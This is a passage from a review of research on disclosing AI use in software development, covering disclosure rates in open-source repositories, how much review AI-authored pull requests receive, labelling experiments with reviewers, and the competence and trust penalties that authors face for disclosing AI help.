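The lowest count comes from *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software* (July 2025), which covers a curated sample of more than 250,000 repositories. It counted explicit mentions by developers, in commit messages, code comments or documentation, of using generative AI to make something. It found 1,292 such mentions in 156 repositories, or about one repository in 1,600. The study predates most of the policies, so its figure shouldn't be treated as current.

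Li, Chase and colleagues (2026) provide more recent and more useful numbers in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*. They compared 11 quantum software projects with 8 mainstream scientific Python projects, such as widely used numerical libraries, from January to September 2026. They searched the text of pull requests for statements about AI after deleting the projects' template text, so that a form asking "did you use AI?" would not count as a yes.

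In the median quantum project, 0.43% of pull requests carried a disclosure of AI use, compared with 4.56% in the median mainstream project. For commits, the researchers counted only attribution lines, and the medians were 0.57% for quantum projects and 1.54% for mainstream ones.

All eight mainstream projects have a template that requests disclosure, but only three of the eleven quantum projects do. This may help explain the tenfold difference in disclosure rates for pull requests, but the two groups also differ in size, subject and contributors, and the rates varied more within each group than between them. The mainstream figure is better evidence that asking achieves little, because fewer than 5% of pull requests in the typical mainstream project contain a disclosure. If AI had helped with 30% of them, a hypothetical but plausible figure, then contributors disclosed about one case in seven.

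One person can also determine a project's disclosure rate. In one of the projects that Li and colleagues studied, half of the commits in 2026 carried a disclosure, but a single maintainer had written 1,107 of those 1,145 commits. Taking the median across projects keeps such a project from distorting the figure for its group, but the project's own rate still mostly reflects one person. Comparing how disclosed and undisclosed work was reviewed there would therefore largely mean comparing that maintainer with the other contributors.

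Li and colleagues also report a survey of the quantum software community in which 715 of 917 people (78%) said they used AI for quantum tasks. That is far higher than the 0.43% found in the repositories, although the two figures don't measure the same thing. The survey's tasks included reading papers and learning concepts, and the respondents may not be the people who open pull requests.

The same researchers organise an annual event at which outsiders fix problems in quantum software for small rewards. Maintainers who took part in 2026 described spending time finding out how contributors had used AI, even when the contribution was otherwise acceptable. A sentence of disclosure would have saved them that time. In written comments about AI, however, only one of nine maintainers raised disclosure on their own, while four mentioned human oversight and three mentioned the burden of reviewing.

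Developers who disclose AI use have often considered how others will see the disclosure. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) describes attribution as strategic communication rather than simple transparency.

### How much review the work gets

The two studies that contradict each other both use AIDev, a collection of more than 932,000 pull requests labelled as written by an AI agent or a human. These labels are not strictly disclosures, because an agent may leave a recognisable trace even if its user declares nothing.

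Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026), in *On Autopilot?*, classed the agent requests opened by a bot account as AI-only and those opened by a person as joint work. For comparison, they collected 174,567 requests with no AI label from the same repositories and period.

Of the joint requests that projects merged, 79.0% had no comment or review from anyone except the author and AI bots, compared with 19.8% of human-only requests. The gap was widest for people the researchers call non-owners, who had written none of the project's existing code before its first AI-assisted request. Their joint requests took an average of 0.18 days (a little over four hours) to merge, compared with 3.68 days for their human-only requests. Gao and colleagues say that about 80% of non-owners' joint requests were merged without explicit review, but the figures in their table work out to 86.8% (11,817 of 13,618).

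Maintainers often accepted AI code from non-owners within hours and without comment, probably because many of these contributors were not strangers. Gao and colleagues fixed ownership at a single date, just before a project's first AI-assisted request, so a developer who joined the following week and then worked there every day still counts as a non-owner. That developer might well have permission to merge their own work. The researchers counted 1,797 people behind the AI-assisted requests, and the 23,765 closed joint requests average about 13 per person, which is a lot for occasional contributors. The researchers themselves suspect that people gave the AI easy jobs, but they did not test this.

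Of the 4,751 AI-only requests that projects merged, only 83, or 1.7%, had no human comment or review. These requests most obviously came from a machine because a bot account had opened them, and perhaps reviewers are more careful when they see a bot's name. Some of the gap between 79.0% and 1.7% could also come solely from how feedback is counted. When a developer asks an agent for a change, reads it, comments and merges it, the comment counts as human feedback if the agent opened the request, but not if the developer did, because the comment then comes from the author.

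*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 agent-authored pull requests, of which 61.4% had no review. In repositories with both agent-authored and human-authored pull requests in the data, 28.9% of the agent-authored ones had no review, compared with 34.5% of the human-authored ones, so AI work was slightly more likely to be reviewed. In the remaining repositories, about 74% of agent-authored pull requests had no review, a figure calculated by subtraction. In this data, the share of pull requests without a review depends far more on which projects are sampled than on whether an agent wrote the code.

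But Duma and colleagues counted reviews by AI programs as well as by people. In the shared repositories, 57.6% of the agent-authored pull requests that received any review had only an AI reviewer. By their counts, people reviewed 30.1% of all the agent-authored pull requests and 30.8% of the human-authored ones, which is practically no difference.

In those reviews, about 26% of human comments on agent-authored pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with fewer than 2% on human-authored ones. Excluding these and other routine commands, people left about 0.43 comments per agent-authored pull request and 0.74 per human-authored one. The lower count isn't necessarily a sign of careless review, since an instruction to an agent can involve a good deal of judgment. Someone has to notice the fault before telling the agent to fix it.

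### The same question over time

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* examined a different collection of agent-authored pull requests, covering each repository's full history. In mid-2025, more than half of the agent-authored pull requests that projects merged had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, about the same as for human work.

| Study | Requests | What "unreviewed" means | AI work unreviewed | Human work unreviewed |
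|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Merged, opened by a person with AI help | No comment or review from another person | 79.0% | 19.8% |
| Gao and colleagues | Merged, opened by a bot | No comment or review from a person | 1.7% | 19.8% |
| Duma and colleagues | Agent-authored, all repositories | No review by a person or an AI | 61.4% | – |
| Duma and colleagues | Shared repositories only | No review by a person or an AI | 28.9% | 34.5% |
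| *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* | Merged, mid-2025 | No human review | Over 50% | About 14% |
| *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* | Merged, early 2026 | No human review | About 14% | About 14% |

Part of the disagreement comes from when the data were collected. AIDev first appeared in 2025, when coding agents were new and people were still trying them out, and the high figures from Gao and colleagues are consistent with the high figure *3100 Opinions* reports for that year. The 79.0% figure is therefore not a reliable description of late 2026.

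The fall may reflect a change in who uses agents rather than greater care. The first users may have worked alone or in small teams with little review, and larger projects with compulsory review may have followed. That would lower the overall rate even if no project changed its practices. *3100 Opinions* also cites work by Yu and colleagues (2026) that found less scrutiny over time, as individual reviewers approved more AI code and commented less once they got used to it. Both could be true if more projects require someone to look at agent-authored code while each regular reviewer looks less closely.

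In *3100 Opinions*, 40.1% of agent-authored pull requests were reviewed only by the developer who invoked the agent, while 21.5% of human pull requests had no reviewer other than the author. Agent-authored work therefore gets more independent review than human work if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. The researchers consider both choices defensible. For catching mistakes, though, the developer's review seems closer to checking one's own work, because the person who instructed the agent is likely to share any misunderstandings in the instructions.

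Another choice is how to weight the projects. Suppose that one busy project merges 1,000 AI changes and leaves 900 of them unreviewed, while nine others merge 100 each and leave 10 unreviewed. Pooling all the changes gives

$$\frac{900 + 9 \times 10}{1000 + 9 \times 100} = \frac{990}{1900} \approx 52\%$$

and the median project has a rate of 10%. The pooled figure describes the typical change, and the median describes the typical project. Gao and colleagues pooled their requests. The researchers behind *3100 Opinions* plotted both measures, and a reader who wants to know how maintainers in general behave should probably prefer the median.

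An average or a share can mislead when read alone, even if both come from the same table. Among merged, human-only pull requests, Gao and colleagues found that those from non-owners received the most reviews, an average of 5.52 each. Yet 23.0% of them received no response from anyone else, compared with 14.7% of those from the most established contributors.

### Whether disclosure caused the review

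All of these studies compare AI work with human work. Measuring the effect of disclosure would require comparing disclosed AI work with similar undisclosed AI work, which is difficult to find because it looks like human work. Duma and colleagues removed 1,044 requests from their human group after finding that bots had made them or that the descriptions mentioned tools like Copilot and Claude, but this method only catches AI work that left a trace.

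The problem is easier to see in symbols. Let $r_D$ be the share of disclosed AI work that gets reviewed, $r_U$ the share for undisclosed AI work, and $r_H$ the share for work that people made without AI. If undisclosed AI work makes up a fraction $u$ of the unlabelled pile, the gap that a researcher observes is

$$r_D - \left[u\,r_U + (1-u)\,r_H\right]$$

while the comparison that bears on disclosure is $r_D - r_U$. Suppose that people review 60% of the labelled work and 80% of the rest, and that half of the unlabelled work involved AI. Disclosure might make no difference, if people review 60% of undisclosed AI work and 100% of human work. Or it might reduce review by 20 points, if they review 80% of each. The GitHub records fit both, because nobody knows $u$ or $r_U$.

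Even $r_D - r_U$ would not show whether disclosure changes review, because the people who disclose are not a random sample and the work they disclose may not be typical. A one-line correction to the documentation needs less review than a change to how a program stores passwords, and an author may be more likely to mention AI in one case than in the other. According to the studies that *3100 Opinions* reviews, code quality doesn't seem to explain which agent-authored requests go through without comment, but the size of the task, the author's standing and the project's usual practices still might.

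Following projects before and after they adopt a disclosure rule would avoid some of these problems, since each project would serve as its own comparison. But projects seldom adopt a disclosure rule by itself. Among the policies that Hora and colleagues classified, the most common combination of subjects was code contributions, human involvement, disclosure and accountability, which appeared together in 35 policies. Maintainers may also use a policy to threaten to close careless requests unread or ban the people who send them. If discussion increased after a project adopted such a policy, it might be because contributors had started testing their code and had more to say about it, or because the maintainers were already overwhelmed and had written the policy for that reason. A fairer test would need projects that changed only the disclosure rule, preferably at dates unrelated to a surge in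 bad requests.

Review activity on GitHub is also a poor measure of how well anyone checked the code. Duma and colleagues put detailed criticism in the same category as "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). A maintainer who reads a change for an hour, finds nothing wrong and merges it without a comment leaves the same record as one who never read it. Another may leave three comments asking which AI tool the contributor used. If the contributor names the tool in the description, the maintainer can use that time to check the code, and the pull request will show less discussion even though the maintainer checked it better.

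## Experiments that put an AI label on identical code

On GitHub, contributors decide what to disclose, so labelled and unlabelled work differ in ways besides the label. An experimenter can avoid this problem by showing the same code to different groups of reviewers and changing only what they learn about its author. If the groups then review the code differently, the cause is either the label or chance.

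Researchers have run at least five experiments of this kind on programmers since 2020. Depending on the experiment, they recorded whether the programmers accepted the code, where they looked, or whether they could repair it. Two of the experiments bear directly on whether a label helps people deal with faulty code, and their results differ.

### Accepting or rejecting a change

In an early experiment, published in 2020 as *Biases and Differences in Code Review Using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*, Huang and colleagues asked 37 students to review pull requests labelled as the work of a man, a woman or a machine. They recorded the students' decisions, eye movements and brain activity. According to Rahman and colleagues, the students accepted slightly fewer of the requests attributed to a machine. The machine was an automatic program repair tool, which typically looks for a small edit that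 makes failing tests pass. The students' caution about such a tool may not tell us much about how reviewers treat a coding assistant that they use themselves.

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026), in *The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions*, ran a much larger experiment with 385 participants. It studied a small but common part of code review, in which a reviewer comments on a few lines, somebody replies with a proposed revision, and a single click on GitHub accepts it. Each participant reviewed a set of changes that included one such revision, and had to accept or reject that revision. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex, whether the label attributed the revision to a human or an AI, and whether the revision was correct. Each person saw only one label, which made it harder to guess what the experiment was about.

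Because only some of the revisions were correct, this design can distinguish a stricter reviewer from a more accurate one. A label that merely made people suspicious would reduce over-compliance (accepting wrong revisions) and increase under-compliance (rejecting right ones). Singh and colleagues found no statistical support for either effect. Complex code, however, significantly increased over-compliance. They had expected this, reasoning that complexity uses up a reviewer's attention and makes a ready-made suggestion more tempting. They had also thought the label might change the effect of complexity, but they found no statistical support for that and treat the differences they did see as exploratory.

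A result like this can't rule out a small effect, but it is possible to estimate how large an effect the experiment could have missed. Suppose that the 385 participants were evenly divided between the two labels and that about half of each group accepted the revision. The standard error of the difference between the groups, which is roughly how far chance alone would typically move it, is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{192} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{193}} \approx 0.051$$

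or 5.1 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, an experiment needs that difference to be about 2.8 standard errors, which here means 14 points. If the label really changed acceptance by 5 points, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in six. (The estimates shrink somewhat if acceptance was far from 50%. At 20%, the 14 points would become 11.)

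A difference in over-compliance is harder to detect, because only people who received an incorrect revision could wrongly accept one. If that was half of the participants, the smallest detectable difference rises to about 20 points. Showing that a label helps more with complex code than with simple code would be harder still, because it requires comparing two differences, each between smaller groups. Even with correct and incorrect revisions pooled, the smallest detectable effect would be about 29 points.

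So the experiment is good evidence against an AI label having a large effect on this kind of decision, but weak evidence against a modest effect. A modest effect would still be useful, because labels take almost no effort to add and a maintainer would be glad to reject five more wrong revisions in every 100 without rejecting more good ones.

Reviewers accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex, which is discouraging for disclosure because an AI label doesn't show how complex the code is. Singh and colleagues recommend review tools that flag complexity and encourage more deliberate decisions. Neither feature requires disclosing who or what wrote the code.

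### Where reviewers look and for how long

A label might change how people review without changing what they decide, and eye tracking can detect this. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (2020), Bertram and colleagues showed people patches made by automatic repair tools, but labelled some of them as human work. When a patch was labelled as machine-made, reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests. This seems sensible, because a repair tool may find an edit that passes the tests without fixing the bug, so a reviewer needs to know what the tests cover.

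Khojah and colleagues applied the same idea to language models in the eye-tracking experiment *Same Scrutiny, More Time*. They recruited 32 practitioners from 20 organisations, with an average of seven years of experience, and had each of them review four Python files of about 77 lines. The code came from versions of two popular open source projects that were old enough that people must have written it. The researchers labelled passages in two of the four files as the work of a fictional AI tool. The seven passages ranged from a couple of lines to a whole function, and each was labelled for some participants but not for others. This is called a Wizard of Oz design because people secretly do the work that participants attribute to a machine.

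The eye tracker recorded fixations, which are pauses of more than a fifth of a second on one spot, and saccades, which are the jumps between fixations. The total length of someone's fixations on a passage shows how long they spent on it. The researchers used the length of the saccades to measure thoroughness, because short jumps suggest close, line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming.

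People spent about 39% longer on a passage when it carried the label, with a 95% credible interval from 9% to 75%. These figures are converted from a modelled effect of 0.33 on a logarithmic scale (interval 0.09 to 0.56; $e^{0.33} \approx 1.39$). The effect varied between passages. The label added about 5 seconds on a six-line passage that took about 15 seconds to review, and 15 seconds, or 60%, on a 25-line passage. It made hardly any difference on the shortest and simplest passages.

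The 60% figure may be too high, because it is the largest of seven estimates and the largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too large. The estimates are noisy because people read at very different speeds. The general pattern, in which the label added more time to harder code, is believable but rests on only seven passages.

The label barely changed the length of the jumps. The estimated effect was 0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.10, so the change was probably no more than about 10% in either direction. Khojah and colleagues conclude that reviewers took longer over labelled code but did not review it more thoroughly. That conclusion depends heavily on using jump length to measure thoroughness. Somebody who reads a function twice in the same small steps makes jumps of the same average length as somebody who reads it once, but is more likely to notice a mistake. The researchers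 cite earlier work in which people who looked longer at buggy code also found more bugs.

The experiment does not show whether the extra time helped participants find more faults, because the researchers did not score how many faults people found. They could have done so, since they had planted faults in all four files, such as a wrong variable or a wrong function call, and participants wrote comments and chose whether to approve each file. The researchers also told participants beforehand that they would not assess performance, which may have made some participants less careful than they are at work.

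It is also unclear which part of the label caused the extra time. Only the labelled passages were highlighted on the screen and shown with the prompt that had supposedly produced them. Of the fourteen participants who said they used the prompt, five treated it as a requirement and checked the code against it, seven read it as documentation, and two did both. One engineer noticed that the prompt and the code did not match and asked the author which was intended. A highlighted note from a human colleague explaining what the code was for might have attracted just as much attention, but the experiment did not test this.

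Twelve of the 32 participants said they looked for different things in the labelled code, and what they looked for varied with their trust in AI. Those who trusted AI more expected its logic to be sound and checked style and consistency, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic.

### Repairing faulty code

The result most favorable to disclosure comes from Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*. They gave 28 people three small Java programs to repair: a program that finds a path through a grid of numbers, a calculator, and a zoo management system. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had written parts of each program, and the researchers had chosen prompts that led it to make mistakes. Copilot's code for the zoo program, for instance, tried to give a lion feathers. The researchers told 14 randomly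 chosen participants that Copilot had generated the code, and told the other 14 nothing about its origin. Everyone had 20 minutes per program and could run the code, edit it and ask Copilot for help.

The informed participants repaired 57.7% of the bugs on average, and the others 44.6% (p = 0.04). With 12 bugs, that is about one and a half more repaired per person. The informed group did better on eight of the bugs, equally well on three and worse on one. Jarmak treats this as strong evidence for provenance labels, but notes that it comes from a laboratory study of short pieces of code. The groups were also small. If the test compared two groups of 14, the p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from about half a percentage point to 26 points, so the true benefit could be negligible or very large.

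Repair is a more demanding measure than rejection, because people have to find and understand a bug to fix it, not just suspect one. But all the programs contained bugs and the participants were there to find them, so the experiment can't show whether the label would also lead people to "fix" correct code.

The informed participants seem to have worked harder. They used the editor's tools for tracing code 4.6 times per task, against 2.8 for the others, spent 23% more time in fixations and rated their own effort higher. Some of this evidence is weak. Tang and colleagues count differences with p below 0.10 as partially significant, and the difference in tracing meets only this threshold, which is looser than usual. They also compared the groups on many measures, and 20 comparisons at that threshold would produce about two such differences by chance alone.

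Heavier use of Copilot could also explain the better repairs. The informed group used it 11.2 times per task, against 6.1 for the others, though this difference was again significant only at the looser threshold. Most participants had never used Copilot before, and hearing that it had written the program may have reminded the informed group that it could help with the repairs.

Eleven of the 14 uninformed participants had not realised that an AI wrote the code. Most people in the experiment were students, and many had just finished an introductory Java course. An experienced reviewer in 2026 may well assume AI was involved unless told otherwise, and a label would then add less than it did here.

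### What reviewers say they do

Practitioners describe a much stronger reaction than Singh and colleagues measured. In Rahman and colleagues' survey, 61.1% of the 239 respondents said they require more evidence before approving an AI-authored pull request than a human-authored one, 27.6% said about the same, and 11.3% said less. If doubts remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-authored request and 19.4% a human-authored one, a gap of 24.5 points.

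They also gave different reasons for approving human-authored and AI-authored requests. For human-authored requests, the most common reason was that tests covered the risky behaviour (41.0%). For AI-authored requests, only 23.8% gave that reason, while 55.2% wanted to be able to reason through all the critical cases themselves, compared with 28.5% for human-authored requests. Yet more of them said they would run or inspect the tests for an AI-authored request (65.0%) than for a human-authored one (52.1%). These answers are compatible, since a reviewer can learn something from running a test without accepting it as proof.

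Respondents selected about three methods of checking difficult logic for both kinds of work. Among those whose answers about remaining doubts could be ranked by strictness, 46.8% gave equally strict answers for both, 11.7% were more lenient with AI, and 41.4% were stricter with it, which accounts for the higher average.

The survey may overstate the difference. Its matched questions made it obvious that authorship was the subject, and respondents who had just answered one version may have felt that the other called for a different answer. Rahman and colleagues did offer "about the same" as an option when they asked for a direct comparison, and more than a quarter of respondents chose it. Those who replied may also have had stronger views than those who didn't. The researchers collected nearly 3,900 email addresses and advertised on LinkedIn, but received only 261 responses.

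Reviewers can also be wrong when they say a label didn't affect them. In the eye-tracking experiment, 20 of the 32 participants said the label had not changed how they reviewed, but Khojah and colleagues found that the labelled code still drew the attention of people in this group. One test manager reported trusting AI code more than human code and paying it little attention unless there was time to spare, but spent longer on both labelled files than on the unlabelled ones. If people can't accurately describe a review they finished minutes earlier, their general statements about how they review deserve some doubt.

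### Why the results differ

The studies asked people to do quite different things:

| Study | What people judged | What they could do | Difference with an AI label or author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Small programs partly written by Copilot | Run, search and edit the code | 57.7% of bugs repaired, against 44.6% |
| Khojah and colleagues | Files written by people | Read and comment, without tests | Longer looks, jumps of the same length |
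| Singh and colleagues | One proposed revision | Accept or reject it | No statistically supported effect |
| Rahman and colleagues | Pull requests in general | Answer questions | 43.9% would block, against 19.4% |

The survey respondents were thinking of real AI-authored pull requests, which differ from human ones in more than their label. When 158 of them explained why such requests are harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, 29.7% the lack of an accountable author who could answer questions, and 26.6% the size of the changes. An experiment with identical code deliberately removes most of these differences. A reviewer could truthfully report being stricter with AI work and still treat two identical changes alike, because they react to the size of a change or to an author who can't explain it. Rahman and colleagues reconcile their survey with the experiments similarly.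 If they are right, much of the extra strictness would occur without any disclosure, since reviewers can see that a change is very large.

The survey question about blocking also applied only when reviewers still had doubts. If that happened in one review out of five, a 24.5-point gap in those reviews would shrink to about 5 points across all reviews, which an experiment with 385 participants would usually miss. The same experiment would almost certainly have found the gap if reviewers had doubts every time. The stated and observed results may therefore not conflict. This would also fit the finding about complexity, because a reviewer who accepts a wrong revision without noticing anything odd has no doubts to act on, however strict they are when in doubt.

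The options open to participants also matter. In the survey, 28.7% said they would ask for specific evidence if they had doubts about an AI-authored request. Participants in the experiment by Singh and colleagues had to accept or reject the revision, so anyone who would normally have asked a question had to decide without asking. Participants in the repair experiment had 20 minutes and a full set of tools, so any extra effort the label prompted could have uncovered the fault.

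The experiments also differ in whether the label was informative. Copilot wrote the code that Tang and colleagues used, and participants thought no human would make some of its mistakes, such as writing the expected answers to the test examples directly into the program. Someone who knows that a model wrote the code can look for that kind of mistake. The labels in the eye-tracking experiment were false, so knowing how language models go wrong would not have helped participants find the planted faults. A true label should help most when AI mistakes are recognisably different from human ones, and this advantage may shrink as models stop making the obvious ones.

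All of these labels were probably easier to notice than a trailer at the bottom of a commit message. Reviewers may also pay less attention to labels once nearly every change carries one, and an experiment with a handful of files can't test that. An experiment at Microsoft under conditions closer to ordinary work found no effect of disclosure on how many comments reviewers left, though comment counts have the same weakness here as on GitHub.

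Jarmak advises teams to compare equivalent changes with and without disclosure, using their real tools and workload. Rahman and colleagues suggest testing a label alone against a label with evidence a reviewer can check, and measuring both the defects reviewers find and the time they take. Either test would have to be large. If reviewers normally catch about half of the faulty changes, each condition would need nearly 1,600 decisions about faulty changes for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-percentage-point improvement. Reviewers at a big software company make that many decisions quickly, but someone would have to plant the faults or wait to find out which changes had them.

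## How disclosure affects the reviewer's opinion of the author

Disclosing AI use can lower a reviewer's opinion of the author even when it doesn't change the reviewer's verdict on the code. This is one form of disclosure penalty, which is a lower rating of an author or their work caused by the statement that AI helped, when the work itself is the same. The penalty affects checking indirectly, because a reviewer who thinks less of an author may read that person's next change more suspiciously, and an author who expects the penalty has a reason not to disclose.

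Two research teams tested for the penalty by asking engineers at a large technology company to rate identical code. One found a clear penalty and the other found none.

### Lower competence ratings at a Chinese company

Gai, Hou and Tu ran their experiment with 1,026 engineers, half of them women, at a large Chinese technology company. All the engineers reviewed the same Python code, but the researchers varied the supposed author's gender and whether that person had used AI (Çıtak, 2025, *Fear of judgment deters women from AI tools*).

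On an 11-point scale, reviewers rated the author's competence 6.80 on average when the author had not used AI and 6.18 when the author had, a drop of 9%. The standardised difference, d, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of individual ratings, was −0.31. If you picked one rating at random from each group, the rating for the author who had used AI would be lower about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

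The engineers gave the code similar average quality ratings with and without AI (the difference was within 0.12 points and could easily be chance, p = 0.265), but they marked down its author. This isn't necessarily unfair. If a tool wrote part of the code, good code is weaker evidence of the author's skill, so a sensible reviewer would rely more on what they assume about an engineer they don't know.

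That defence is weaker for the gender result. Competence ratings fell by 0.83 points for women who used AI and by 0.41 for men. The engineers also thought that women who used AI had contributed less of the code themselves (35%, against 40% for men), but adjusting for this did not remove the gender difference in ratings. Gai told Canadian HR Reporter (*‘Competence penalty’*) that men were not penalised at all, but the reported results show the 0.41-point drop.

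The overall gender difference is also less certain than it looks. A drop of 0.62 points at d = −0.31 implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 2.0. With four groups of about 256 people, the standard error of the difference between the two drops is roughly

$$\sqrt{4 \times \frac{2.0^2}{256}} = 0.25$$

and the difference itself is 0.42. If AI use really cost men and women the same, chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eleven. The evidence is much stronger for one group of reviewers. Men who had not adopted the company's AI tool rated women 1.79 points lower for using it (d = −0.89), which is too much to put down to chance even though perhaps only 170 people were in that comparison.

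Whether the reviewers had adopted the tool mattered most. Those who had not adopted it deducted 0.90 points for AI use (d = −0.46), while those who had adopted it deducted almost nothing (d = −0.02).

### No detectable penalty at Microsoft

In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues report an experiment with 447 Microsoft engineers in October and November 2025. Each engineer reviewed four pieces of code by four fictional authors, who had gender-neutral names and pictures. Two of the authors were Level 1 engineers, the most junior grade, and two were Principal Engineers. At each grade, one author's commit message ended "AI was used to assist with code generation", and the other's ended "No AI was used in generating the code".

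The researchers combined four ratings of the author into a competence score. Authors who had used AI scored 0.034 lower (95% CI for the difference −0.130 to 0.061, d = −0.07, p = 0.481). Reviewers did not rate these authors as lazier, report being less likely to recommend hiring them, or leave a different number of comments.

Butler and colleagues calculate that the penalty at the Chinese company would be about −0.28 on their scale. Their interval excludes a penalty that large but includes one nearly half that size.

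The same engineers did mark down junior authors. For the same code, a Principal Engineer scored 0.178 higher on competence than a Level 1 engineer, and the code scored 0.148 higher. Reviewers thought the junior authors' code was of lower quality, harder to read and less secure. The job title therefore changed reviewers' opinion of both the code and its author, while at the Chinese company AI use changed only their opinion of the author. Many review tools show the author's title by default, and nobody treats this as a disclosure.

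Reviewers thought the junior authors' code was worse but did not leave more comments on it. Three of the four pieces of code contained two to four planted bugs, but the researchers counted comments rather than bugs found, so it is unclear whether a lower opinion of a junior author led to a better review.

### Whether the penalty fades as AI becomes normal

Butler and colleagues attribute the different results mainly to the fact that nearly everyone at Microsoft uses AI. Of their participants, 97.8% used it to generate code and 81.2% used it in reviewing, while only 41% of engineers at the Chinese company had ever tried its tool.

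It is possible to check whether this explanation fits the numbers. If a share $n$ of reviewers do not use AI, and both kinds of reviewer behave as they did at the Chinese company, the average penalty should be about

$$d \approx -0.46\,n - 0.02\,(1-n)$$

At Microsoft, where $n$ is about 0.02, this predicts a penalty of −0.03, which the experiment could not have distinguished from zero. (The overall penalty of −0.31 at the Chinese company implies that about two thirds of the reviewers there were non-adopters.)

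The fit is encouraging, but people choose whether to adopt AI. Using it may make people more tolerant of others who do, or tolerant people may be more likely to adopt it. In the second case, a company would not remove the penalty by making everyone use the tool. Neither experiment can show which explanation is right, and the Microsoft experiment had only about ten participants who never used AI to write code. The estimate for adopters at the Chinese company is also imprecise. If there were about 350 of them, the true penalty among them could be as large as −0.2.

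Another possibility is that many of the Microsoft engineers never noticed the disclosure. It was one sentence in a short commit message, while the author's title was in a header that stayed on the screen. The researchers did not ask each participant whether they had seen it. Some had, because reviewers' optional written feedback mentioned AI in 28 of 238 responses about code with the disclosure, compared with 7 of 236 about code without it. But if fewer than about 46% noticed the disclosure, the results do not rule out a penalty among them as large as the one at the Chinese company.

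The experiment also compared a statement that AI was used with a statement that it wasn't, whereas reviewers normally see no statement at all. Each participant saw both statements twice, so careful readers may have guessed what the experiment was about. Microsoft also sells an AI coding assistant, so its engineers have more reason than most to think well of such tools, although the Chinese company had promoted its own tool for a year and the penalty remained.

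Experiments outside software also suggest that people who don't use AI impose most of the penalty. In a hiring task in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2024), participants had a financial incentive to choose well, and those who did not use AI themselves were less likely to hire AI users.

If the penalty comes from non-users, it will last as long as there are plenty of them. *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (Makridis, 2026) uses Gallup surveys of more than 30,000 American employees. By early 2026, just over 27% used AI frequently and 21% used it occasionally, which leaves about half who used it rarely or never. With $n$ at 0.5, the formula gives a penalty of −0.24. Since 2024, most of the growth in frequent use has come from people who already used AI occasionally, so the group of non-users has been shrinking slowly.

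A programmer in 2026 is much more likely than an accountant to have a reviewer who uses AI. LeadDev's *Are you paying the AI competence penalty?* (2025) cites LeadDev's own survey, in which 98% of respondents had adopted AI tools or were exploring them, though "exploring" could mean very little.

### Trust in people who disclose

Schilke and Reimann studied trust in people who disclose AI use, rather than opinions of their competence. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports that across their 13 experiments, with more than 5,000 participants, trust fell by 16%, 18% and 20% in different situations. The tasks ranged from analytics to creative writing. According to Butler and colleagues, trust fell even when people said they had used AI only for proofreading. The effect was weaker among people who liked technology, but it didn't disappear.

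People trusted an AI agent working alone more than they trusted a person who disclosed using AI for the same task. Schilke and Reimann think this is because it is unclear who is responsible when a person and a tool share the work. Having a named engineer sign for the code, as in the Microsoft experiment, may avoid that problem.

*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) examines why trust falls after disclosure. In its example, a human resources manager tells colleagues that she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. The colleagues might feel that this isn't how people normally do the job, then that she can't be very committed to it, and then that the shortlist doesn't reflect her own judgement. The researchers found these reactions in written interviews and confirmed the sequence in an experiment. The result replicated, but the same team ran the replication and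 used the same kind of imaginary scenario.

The sequence omits competence because a disclosure can suggest either that the author is more capable with the tool or that they can't manage without it. A reviewer could therefore consider an author competent and still be less willing to rely on them.

Schilke and Reimann treat the fall in trust as a problem, partly because people who trust each other less spend more on monitoring. In an ordinary team the extra monitoring is a drawback, but in review it may be the purpose of disclosure, since a reviewer who trusts an author less has more reason to look up the citations or run the tests. However, the participants were rating how much they trusted someone and had no faulty work to find, so the experiments can't show whether less trust leads to better checking.

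The type of work matters too. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* describes experiments in which people criticised AI use much less for practical tasks such as writing code than for social ones. This may help explain why Schilke and Reimann found a penalty across so many tasks and Butler and colleagues found none for code. It can't explain why the Chinese engineers penalised AI use, because they were also reviewing code.

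*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, a 2026 experiment with news readers, compared disclosures with different levels of detail about AI use and found that not all of them lowered trust. About two thirds of the participants preferred a detailed disclosure. In interviews, readers said that whether they checked an article's sources depended mainly on their interest in the topic and secondarily on trust. Interest probably also affects what professional reviewers check, though they have less freedom to skip parts that don't interest them.

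### Reasons to keep quiet

Reif, Larrick and Soll tested whether workers are right to expect a penalty for using AI at work. Reif told PsyPost that employees at several organisations had been reluctant to use generative AI because of how it would look, not because of problems with its output. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (2025) reports their four experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to think them less competent and less motivated if they used AI, and others did. Some comparisons were with people who got help from another source, so the penalty wasn't simply for needing help.

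Disclosing AI use can lower a worker's pay. Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues (2025) found in *The AI Penalization Effect* that people reduced the pay of workers who used AI. An employer might justify this by saying the work took less effort, but a worker who discloses would lose the same amount whether or not that reason is fair.

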